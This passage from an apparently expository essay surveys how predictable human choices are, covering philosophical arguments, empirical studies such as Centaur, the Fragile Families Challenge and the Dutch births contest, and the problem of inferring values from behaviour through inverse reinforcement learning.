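MacIntyre had earlier gone further, concluding in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists could never give scientific explanations, because these require a kind of predictability that social events lack. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, pointing out that it would make social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but argued that many human events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves is part of what those events are. If the nurse learns to call her tiredness "burnout", she may come to see resigning as protecting her health rather than as giving up.

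The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how such words come into use and how they affect people. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) describes a "looping effect", in which experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise their descriptions. Hacking calls people "moving targets" for the sciences that study them. The first example he worked on was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases attracted attention, and some psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms their doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Psychiatrists added the new features to their descriptions, and therapists encouraged patients to reveal further personalities. The psychiatrists also decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood,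 and patients began to recover memories of it.

A name alone would not have done this. Hacking emphasises the clinics, the professional society, the training weekends and the television talk shows through which patients and experts influenced each other. He doesn't argue about whether the disorder was real, only that people could not experience themselves or deal with their families and employers in this way in 1955, and that by 1985 they could. Like penicillin, it was something new that people could take up, although few of them would have described it as a choice.

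In 1983 Hacking confidently predicted that there would never be "split bars", where people with multiple personality could meet as gay people meet in gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one. He was wrong about what people would want once they had come to see themselves as having multiple personality. He already had the concept of a split bar when he made the prediction, so this case differs from the wheel, where the forecaster lacks the concept.

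Looping does not always prevent prediction. A psychiatrist who knew how patients respond to a diagnosis could allow for the response, just as a pollster can allow for the effect of a published poll. But Hacking saw no reason to expect any two classifications to have the same history, so what psychiatrists learned from one would not reliably apply to the next. It can also be hard to tell whether people have changed. An early survey in London found autism in about 4.5 children in 10,000, and later estimates were ten times as high. Hacking attributed part of the rise to schools and doctors learning to notice the symptoms, and part to wider criteria.

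### Preferences formed in choosing

Economists often describe a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that people choose the outcome with the highest number. The economist James Buchanan objected that this leaves people nothing to decide. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), he considered the common remark that a market produces results so orderly that an all-knowing mind might have designed them. If everyone came to the market with a fixed utility function, a designer who knew all the functions and constraints could work out the same results and impose them by decree.

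Buchanan denied that people have utility functions before they choose. An economist can later write down a function that fits someone's series of choices, but the act of choosing produced that function. People entering a market don't yet know what they will choose. He concluded that it is logically impossible for even an all-knowing designer to know their choices in advance, unless people lack free will.

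That conclusion does not follow. Suppose a man likes tea and coffee equally and gives each a value of 5, and that every cup he drinks raises the value of that drink by 1. On Monday the café has run out of tea, so he has coffee. Coffee is now worth 6 to him, and on Tuesday he chooses it although tea is available. His preference for coffee did not exist on Sunday, so he could not have reported it then. But anyone who knew the rule and what the café had in stock could have predicted both his preference and his choice. Other people may be able to predict a preference that a person has not yet formed and does not know about, and an algorithm can form preferences as it runs.

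The premise is more plausible than the conclusion. The nurse may have no settled view of how much free evenings matter to her until she has to weigh them against her pay. If so, her manager could question her closely on Monday and still learn little about what she will choose on Friday, because she would not yet have an answer. Rizzo (2014) takes from Buchanan the idea that choosing is a process of invention and self-creation, and infers that the case for letting people choose cannot rest only on satisfying preferences they already have. That case could hold even if someone could predict what they would come to prefer.

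### Machine predictions of people

In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2021) makes a related case against the programs that employers, banks and police forces use to forecast what people will do. She argues that people are complex adaptive systems, and therefore ambiguous and inherently unpredictable. In her view, machine learning inherits the outlook of Descartes and Newton, because its tools classify the world in order to forecast it. When these tools classify people, they impose an order on lives that are still changing. The patterns they find are often old conventions and stereotypes, and the people who fit them least suffer most from the tools' errors.

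Suppose a hospital trains a program on records from decades when many nurses resigned after having a child. The program may rate a young woman as likely to leave, although employers now offer part-time posts that the nurses in the records never had. The hospital may then refuse to train her, even if she doesn't intend to leave.

Others think that regularities with exceptions are enough for a science of human behaviour. The philosopher Lee McIntyre (not Alasdair MacIntyre) argues in a book defending laws in social science that the obstacles are not unique to the study of people. He thinks critics compare social science with an idealised picture of natural science. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013) also defends the natural sciences as a model for studying messy social life, but suggests that people have somewhat misunderstood how those sciences explain things. Weather forecasters also study an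 open system that never exactly repeats itself, and their forecasts for tomorrow can still be useful.

This is a good answer to the claim that people are inherently unpredictable, if that means no forecast about them can be better than a guess. An insurer needs to know only roughly how many drivers will crash, not which ones, and MacIntyre's own list of predictable things includes patterns of this kind. How well programs can predict individual lives is an empirical question. This is a weaker answer to Birhane's complaint about harm, because a pattern that is accurate for a group can still lead a hospital to treat a member of that group unfairly.

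Records of past choices do not help predict when people will choose options that do not exist yet. A program trained on every medical record up to 1940 might have predicted quite well which patients would call a doctor and which doctors would operate. But those records would not have helped it predict that doctors would prescribe penicillin, because they contained no example of anyone doing so.

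## How well people are predicted now: laboratory choices, survey answers and life outcomes

Researchers can measure how well a program predicts people's choices when the options already exist and there are records of similar choices. They train the program on some of the records, have it predict the rest, and compare its predictions with what people did. In recent tests, programs predicted some survey answers almost as well as people matched their own earlier answers when asked again, but they predicted most life events hardly better than guessing.

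### Measures and ceilings

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are right, is the simplest score, but it means little without a comparison. If 90 of a hospital's 100 nurses stay each year, predicting "stay" for all of them is right 90 per cent of the time but doesn't identify any of the ten who will leave. To be useful, a program has to be more accurate than always predicting the most common outcome, not just more accurate than a coin toss.

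For quantities such as income or school grades, researchers often report the share of variance explained, written R<sup>2</sup>:

R<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (sum of the forecasts' squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose three nurses stay for 2, 4 and 9 years, and earlier nurses stayed for 5 years on average. Guessing 5 each time gives squared errors of 9, 1 and 16, a total of 26. Forecasts of 3, 4 and 7 years give 1, 0 and 4, a total of 5, so R<sup>2</sup> is 1 − 5/26, or about 0.81. Perfect forecasts score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Because the errors are squared, a low R<sup>2</sup> overstates how much the forecasts reduce the typical error. With an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it is when guessing the average.

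People also sometimes change their answers to the same question, so a program should not be expected to match every answer. Some researchers ask everyone the same questions twice and divide the program's accuracy by the share of answers people repeat. A program that predicts 60 per cent of answers correctly, for people who repeat 80 per cent of theirs, has a normalised accuracy of 0.75.

A person's consistency is a useful benchmark for forecasts of their answers, but a forecast can be more accurate than the person is consistent. Suppose the nurse says she dislikes night shifts four times out of five, depending on how she has slept. Two of her answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a forecaster who always predicts "dislike" will be right 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster who also knew how she had slept might do better.

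### Laboratory choices

Psychologists have usually written a separate theory for each kind of choice, such as one for gambles and another for learning by trial and error. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a single program, Centaur, to predict them all. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. The researchers wrote out each session in ordinary English, including the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

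Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur gives every option a probability. Its score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. Giving each of two options a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, so it typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e<sup>−0.44</sup> ≈ 0.64). A set of older psychological and statistical models averaged 0.56, or 57 per cent, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, or 56 per cent. Centaur beat the older models in all but one experiment.

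Part of this lead may come from the design of the comparison, because Centaur is given a person's earlier choices in the session and can adjust to that person's habits, while each older model had one set of parameters for everybody.

Centaur also did well on tasks that differed from those in its training. In one experiment from its training, people pick spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets, it typically gave people's choices a probability of 60 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the older model. In a game with three options instead of two, the figures were 66 and 38 per cent, so the older model was hardly better than a random guess. On questions based on an American law school admission test, which required a kind of logical reasoning not covered in its training data, Centaur typically gave people's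 answers a probability of only 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

A harder test is to let the program play by itself, so that its own choices become the history for its next ones and small errors can build up. Centaur scored about as well as people in a slot-machine task, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8. In the treasure task, some of its runs repeated whatever choices had been rewarded, some planned ahead, and some mixed the two. People vary in the same way, so Centaur had not just learned to imitate an average player.

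One follow-up suggests that a short rule can sometimes predict choices as well as Centaur. People chose between two products after seeing good or bad ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues gave the choices to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which proposed that people count the good ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the three in the original study, but less well than Centaur did. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and found that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, which can be written in one line and fitted as well as Centaur in this small task. The new rule gives only the probability of each choice, so it doesn't specify which product a person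 will choose.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it explains anything about the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur matches people's behaviour because it uses similar processes, or only because of what it learned from the experiments it was trained on.

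Centaur may rely on shortcuts, which are regularities in the data that have little to do with the task. If people often press the same button twice in a row, a program can predict many presses without using the instructions. The magic-carpet test doesn't rule this out, since a habit of repeating choices would carry over from spaceships to carpets. A better test would change the instructions so that people behaved differently, then check whether Centaur's predictions changed to match. A shortcut that works is as useful as a theory to someone who only wants to predict the next choice, but it becomes a problem when circumstances change, which is also when a forecast would be most valuable.

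The experiments are a narrow sample of human choice. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came mostly from rich Western countries, that the data include little about each person's age, personality or background, and that they had to leave out experiments they could not describe in text.

### Survey answers and simulated people

A slot-machine experiment reveals little about the person playing. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how individuals would respond, using interviews about their lives. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the US population, and had an AI interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours. They simulated each person by giving a language model the full transcript and telling it to answer as that person would. The simulations and the people both answered 177 questions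 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and habits. The people answered the same questions again two weeks later.

The simulations gave the same answer as the person 68.85 per cent of the time, and the people repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time. The normalised accuracy is therefore

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political views reached 0.71.

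In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper with a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and more comparisons. The raw figures below are theirs. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

| Basis of the forecast | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
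| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, already gives a normalised accuracy of 0.75, so a score of 0.85 is less remarkable than it sounds. The two-hour interviews still clearly helped, because they raised accuracy to 0.85 while demographic facts barely improved on 0.75.

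The interview transcript contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. When Park and colleagues removed a random four-fifths of the conversation, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

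The interviews did not improve predictions of choices about money. Participants played five games for real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for each game gave an error of 0.28. The simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, however much information about the person they were given. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so better predictions were possible. A model with further training reached 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to "hyper-rationality", a tendency of the simulated people to pick whatever earns the most. They add that an interview may reveal what people value without showing how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake.

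Companies already sell simulations of individuals, often called "digital twins". The largest independent test of them gave much weaker results than Park's. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular news article or apply for a particular job.

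Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one-sixth of the scale and scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts. The hundreds of other answers given to the twins therefore added almost nothing to their accuracy on this measure.

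The twins did help a little in telling people apart. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people's answers, compared with 0.15 for predictions from demographic facts alone. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in who scored higher and who scored lower. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question.

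The first version of Park's paper reported far higher correlations, but as Peng and colleagues point out, it correlated each person's predicted and actual answers across many questions. If people are asked how much they like holidays and how much they like queues, a program with no information about any of them can guess "a lot" and "not much" and match the pattern of almost everyone's answers. It still can't identify who likes holidays more than others do. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which tests whether a program can predict how individuals differ.

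The two projects also tested their simulations on different kinds of questions. Park's were mostly about attitudes and circumstances that are likely to come up in a long conversation about someone's life, whereas Peng's studies often put people in situations that their earlier answers hardly covered. Better models and richer information may also matter. In the revised study, simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person 61 per cent of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73 per cent) than with the generic simulation (64 per cent).

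A low average error can hide a model's failure to tell people apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares several models' predictions of people's personality scores from texts they had written. Many of the models had low average errors because they predicted scores close to the average, which is nearly right for most people but wrong for anyone unusual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only to a limited extent.

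### Life outcomes

An eviction or a bad school report depends on many choices, both the person's own and other people's, though it is not exactly a choice itself. The best-known attempt to predict such outcomes was the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families repeatedly, tested the children and visited their homes.

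The contest gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest.

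No team did well. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, gives the best R<sup>2</sup> as 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Salganik and colleagues also tried a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The teams used many different methods, yet their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They also tended to miss the same families, usually those with outcomes far from the average.

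A forecast with a low R<sup>2</sup> can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying …* points out that the contest's scores are hard to compare because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Only 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly split families into two halves, one with a 2 per cent risk of eviction and the other with a 10 per cent risk. Its R<sup>2</sup> would be less than 0.03, even though the second half's risk was five times as high. A charity could use that forecast to decide where to offer advice, but not to identify which families would lose their homes.

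The scores did not show why prediction had failed. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that "either luck plays a major role in people's lives" or social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which.

### Why the forecasts failed

To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best program had predicted. They also divided the error of any such forecast into two parts:

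average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error comes from failing to find the true average for such people. Suppose four children have the same records, and their grades are 2, 3, 3 and 4. The best single forecast is 3, with an average squared error of 0.5. A program that predicts 3.2 has an average squared error of 0.54, of which 0.5 is irreducible and 0.04 is learning error. The 0.5 is irreducible only with the records the forecaster has. A new fact that distinguished the four children could reduce it.

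The interviews suggested what information the predictions may have lacked. Bella, as Lundberg and colleagues call her, had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. These events happened after she was nine, so nobody could have recorded them by that age. Charles attended school online and usually did well, but during the term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the program had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother made him come back upstairs.

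Other facts were missing from the data. Lola did better than expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in difficulties. Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. When the survey asked Hennessey, at age nine, how close she felt to her mother, she gave the lowest of four answers, "not very close", which put her in the same category as children with much milder problems.

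A longer questionnaire might have recorded the neighbour, but it would have made learning harder. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model that uses only 1,000 variables, singly and in pairs, has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the contest provided outcomes for only 2,121 families. Adding people would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error, while adding variables would reduce the irreducible error but might increase the learning error. Lundberg and colleagues expect most forecasts of lives from surveys to face this difficulty, though less so when the forecast covers a very short time or the outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value.

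### Hundreds of outcomes and millions of people

The contest's six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen from the same study. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds …*, they trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and report a median R<sup>2</sup> of 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

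For each outcome, Cantrell and colleagues also fitted a model with a single variable, chosen automatically. The median advantage of the elaborate procedure over this simple one was 0.01. The few very predictable outcomes were mostly things that persist or develop regularly, such as height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other. Height had an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine predicted it just as well. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and had data from only 2,121 families for these results. They note that newer methods, including models already trained on many kinds of tables, might do better.

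A contest in the Netherlands tested whether much more data would improve predictions. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* that 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government records on about six million people, covering their families, jobs, taxes, homes and neighbourhoods for up to 25 years.

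Most people do not have a child in a given three years, so accuracy would reward a program for always predicting "no". The contest used the F1 score instead, which combines precision, the share of predicted births that happened, with recall, the share of actual births that the program predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best program using government records had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.64, for an F1 of 0.59. The best program using survey data had an F1 of 0.76. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91 per cent did, but it missed a third of all those who had one. A language model and another large network trained on the government records did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people made little difference.

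The survey data gave better predictions largely because the survey asked whether and when people intended to have a child, which the government does not ask. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, higher than most of the survey entries and all of the entries based on government records of millions of people. The scores are not quite comparable because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey program also did better when Sivak and colleagues tested both programs on the same people.

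Sivak and colleagues then estimated the highest score any forecaster could have reached. They simulated a population in which people know what they want and act on it consistently, so that only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception makes the outcome uncertain. For a group like the one in the survey, a forecaster who knew everyone's wishes would reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true ceiling could be higher, because better medical data might explain some of what the simulation treats as chance. It could also be lower, because the simulation leaves out changes of mind, the loss of partners and other kinds of luck. The best actual forecasts scored well below the simulated ceiling, so chance in reproduction accounts for only part of their failure.

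### Groups, familiar tasks and single lives

A group is much easier to predict than its members, because individual surprises partly cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 nurses has a 10 per cent chance of leaving this year, and they decide independently. The number who leave will be between 81 and 119 in about 19 years out of 20, so the hospital can plan its recruitment quite well. But the best forecast for each nurse is that she will stay, and that forecast will be wrong for everyone who leaves.

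Simulated people can be useful in the same way. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a program that predicts how groups divide over survey questions, without using records of individuals. On new questions from surveys like those in its training, about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have had to move to match the real split, compared with about 5.6 per cent when the national figure was used for every group. The program also got the direction of differences between groups right 84 per cent of the time. Peng's twins predicted individuals poorly, but their average answer to a question was about as close to the true average as the average answer of ten real people would be.

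Averaging also makes outcomes within a single life easier to predict. Cantrell and colleagues found that scales combining several questions, such as a family's hunger, unpaid bills and evictions, were more predictable than other outcomes, with a median R<sup>2</sup> of 0.06 compared with 0.02, though 0.06 is still very low. Combining answers removes some of the noise, but it does not help forecasters foresee events such as a father's death.

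The more successful forecasts of individuals used information closely related to what they predicted. Centaur was given the person's previous choices in the same game, and Park's simulations had a long account of the person's life and answered questions close to its subject. The weaker forecasts concerned unfamiliar situations or outcomes years later. Length of time alone does not determine predictability, since height remains predictable for years and a choice in a money game can be hard to predict on the same day.

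Low scores for predicting life outcomes are poor evidence about choice itself. An employer decides whether a mother loses her job, and a couple who have chosen to have a child may not conceive. A program could correctly predict what everyone would choose in every situation and still fail in the contests, because it lacked data on which situations they would face. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R<sup>2</sup> of only 0.013 for lifespan, which is largely not a matter of choice.

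The failures also do not show that better prediction is impossible. People can fail to predict something that follows exact rules, as Turing's Manchester program showed. A different kind of evidence can also improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than …* reports that language models could predict the abilities and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they had written. The essays were decades old before any program could use them this way. But the Dutch contest suggests that collecting more records of the same kind will not be enough.

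As in the brain-scanner experiments, the people in these successful tests did not learn what the program had predicted, so they had no chance to defy it. The researchers had also fixed the options beforehand, so the results do not answer Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments about new ideas. Centaur is an algorithm that matches many human choices, but assigning a probability of 64 per cent to the option people choose does not reproduce the process that led to the choice.

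The nurse's choice on Friday is closer to the cases that are easier to predict. It has two known options and is only four days away, which leaves little time for an event like the death of Bella's father to change it. Her manager might learn something from records of other nurses, and more from a long conversation about her life. But the Dutch results suggest he should start by asking her what she intends to do.

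## Why predicting choices does not reveal what a person values

Suppose the manager correctly predicts that the nurse will stay at the hospital. He still does not know whether she wants to stay. She may love the work, or she may long to leave but be too frightened of change. If he wants to help her, he should offer a longer contract in the first case and encourage her to leave in the second. Researchers face the same problem in value learning, where they try to have a machine infer what people want from evidence about them instead of giving it a full statement of what they want.

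### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which earn the most reward. A reward function defines success by assigning a number to each outcome. For chess, the numbers can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It is much less clear what numbers would teach a robot to clean a table, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from what people do and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

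A program that analyses drivers' routes, for example, might describe each route by its length, traffic and hills, and start with an estimated penalty for each, representing how much drivers dislike it. It calculates which routes drivers with those dislikes would take and compares them with the real ones. If the real drivers climb fewer hills than predicted, the program raises the penalty for hills and repeats the calculation until the two sets of routes match on average. Google Maps researchers did this with 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

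The program also has to assume how well people pursue what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest model says that people always choose what is best for them. A more common one, Boltzmann rationality, says that they usually do, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For someone choosing between cake and fruit, it gives

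P(cake) = e<sup>βc</sup> / (e<sup>βc</sup> + e<sup>βf</sup>)

where c and f are the values of cake and fruit to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If she takes cake 88 per cent of the time, β(c − f) is the logarithm of 0.88/0.12, or about 2. Cake might be worth 2 more than fruit to her, with a β of 1, or 1 more, with a β of 2. If β were −1, fruit would be worth 2 more than cake. The choices give only the product, so the conclusion that she prefers cake depends on assuming that β is positive.

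Several reward functions may fit a person's choices even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a woman turns left at the church every morning on her way to buy coffee. Either a reward for drinking coffee or a reward for turning left at the church would explain this. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine acts in the environment where it learned. It may do harm in a new environment. If the café moves to the other side of town, a machine that has learned the reward for turning left will still send her left. Watching where she goes after the move would show which of the two reward functions fits.

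### The cake and the fruit

There is another ambiguity that no amount of watching can remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a chooser into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

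p(R) = π

An observer can learn at most π, and has to infer both p and R from it. If someone always takes cake when offered cake or fruit, at least three pairs of p and R fit that behavior.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Predicted choice | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Takes what she wants most | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit | Takes what she wants least | Cake | Fruit |
| Neither | Takes cake from habit | Cake | Either |

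All three predict her choice perfectly, yet someone trying to help her would act differently depending on which one they used. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in any experiment, so running experiments would not help.

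When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to pairs, each made up of what a person wants and how she acts on it, and measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a woman's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter. "She wants nothing and just behaves like this" and "she wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds" each add only a few bits. A more believable account would also have to state how much she wants various things and which of her choices were mistakes. None of this is needed to predict her, so a preference for short programs favours the first two descriptions over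 the believable one.

Preferring the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposites. If a reward function and a planner together fit the woman's behaviour, reversing both fits it equally well. In the reversed version, she wants everything she seemed to avoid and always picks what she wants least, yet the program is only slightly longer.

The results about absurd pairs and reversed pairs are proven, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one, but the claim that a believable account must be much longer is a conjecture. The result about reversed pairs holds even if that conjecture is false. As evidence for the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's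 wants would have to include the size of this bias for each product.

Nobody believes that a woman who always takes cake really wants fruit, but her choices alone can't rule it out. People rule it out by relying on assumptions about what people are like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share many of these assumptions. They hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from data.

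### Adding assumptions about error

An observer who knows either what people want or how they err can infer much about the other from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that economists studying professional tennis could safely assume that players want to win the game, which let the economists work out that players had distorted beliefs about their own serves. Given an accurate model of how people err, a machine could similarly infer what they want.

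However, small errors in such an assumption can lead to large errors in the inferred values. Suppose a man is only just willing to give up a pleasure worth 1 today for better health in thirty years. If the machine assumes that he values each year at 95 per cent of the year before, it infers that the better health is worth about 4.7 to him. If it assumes 90 per cent, it infers about 23.6. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a mild mistake about how people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. But they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which better models of human error led to better inferences.

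People also act on false beliefs. Someone may choose carrot cake every day because she thinks it is good for her. A model built on the assumption that she knows the facts will represent her as wanting carrot cake for its own sake. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows formally how a reward function learned from such choices mixes up goals and beliefs.

Some people are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a service that recommends films to someone who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. If the service assumes only that she eventually does about as well as if she had always picked the best genre, it can learn which genre that is, but not how much better it is than the others. If it instead assumes that she chooses with Boltzmann noise of a known size and that her own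 estimates become accurate, it can also learn how far apart the genres are, for example from her ending up choosing thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and westerns 10 per cent. This extra information depends on the stronger assumptions, so it may be wrong if they are.

A machine could instead learn how people err from cases in which their goals are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. In simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and somebody has to supply the correct rewards. Supplying them is easy when the task is to move a robot arm to a target, but for a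 nurse choosing a career, whoever labels the examples has to decide what she really wants, which the machine was supposed to work out.

### Experiments, speech and looking inside

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when a machine can detect a bias by interfering. Suppose a restaurant is good on half of all evenings, and a diner always recognises a good meal but mistakes 40 per cent of bad meals for good ones. She experiences a good meal on

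0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

of her visits. If her bias never changes, she will choose restaurants exactly as an unbiased diner would if this one were good on 70 per cent of evenings. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone who sees only which restaurants she chooses can do no better than guess whether she is biased.

Confirmation bias is different, because it grows with confidence. A diner who is already sure that a restaurant is excellent explains away nearly every bad meal, so the machine can detect her bias by arranging a series of them. An unbiased diner will give up on the restaurant, while the biased one will keep coming back. The test does not work on a diner who sometimes fails to recognize a good meal but never mistakes a bad one for good, because a series of bad meals affects her just as it affects an unbiased diner. The proof also assumes that both diners want good meals and choose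 by a known method, so it can separate two accounts of how someone perceives her dinners, but it doesn't rule out the strange pairs in the cake example.

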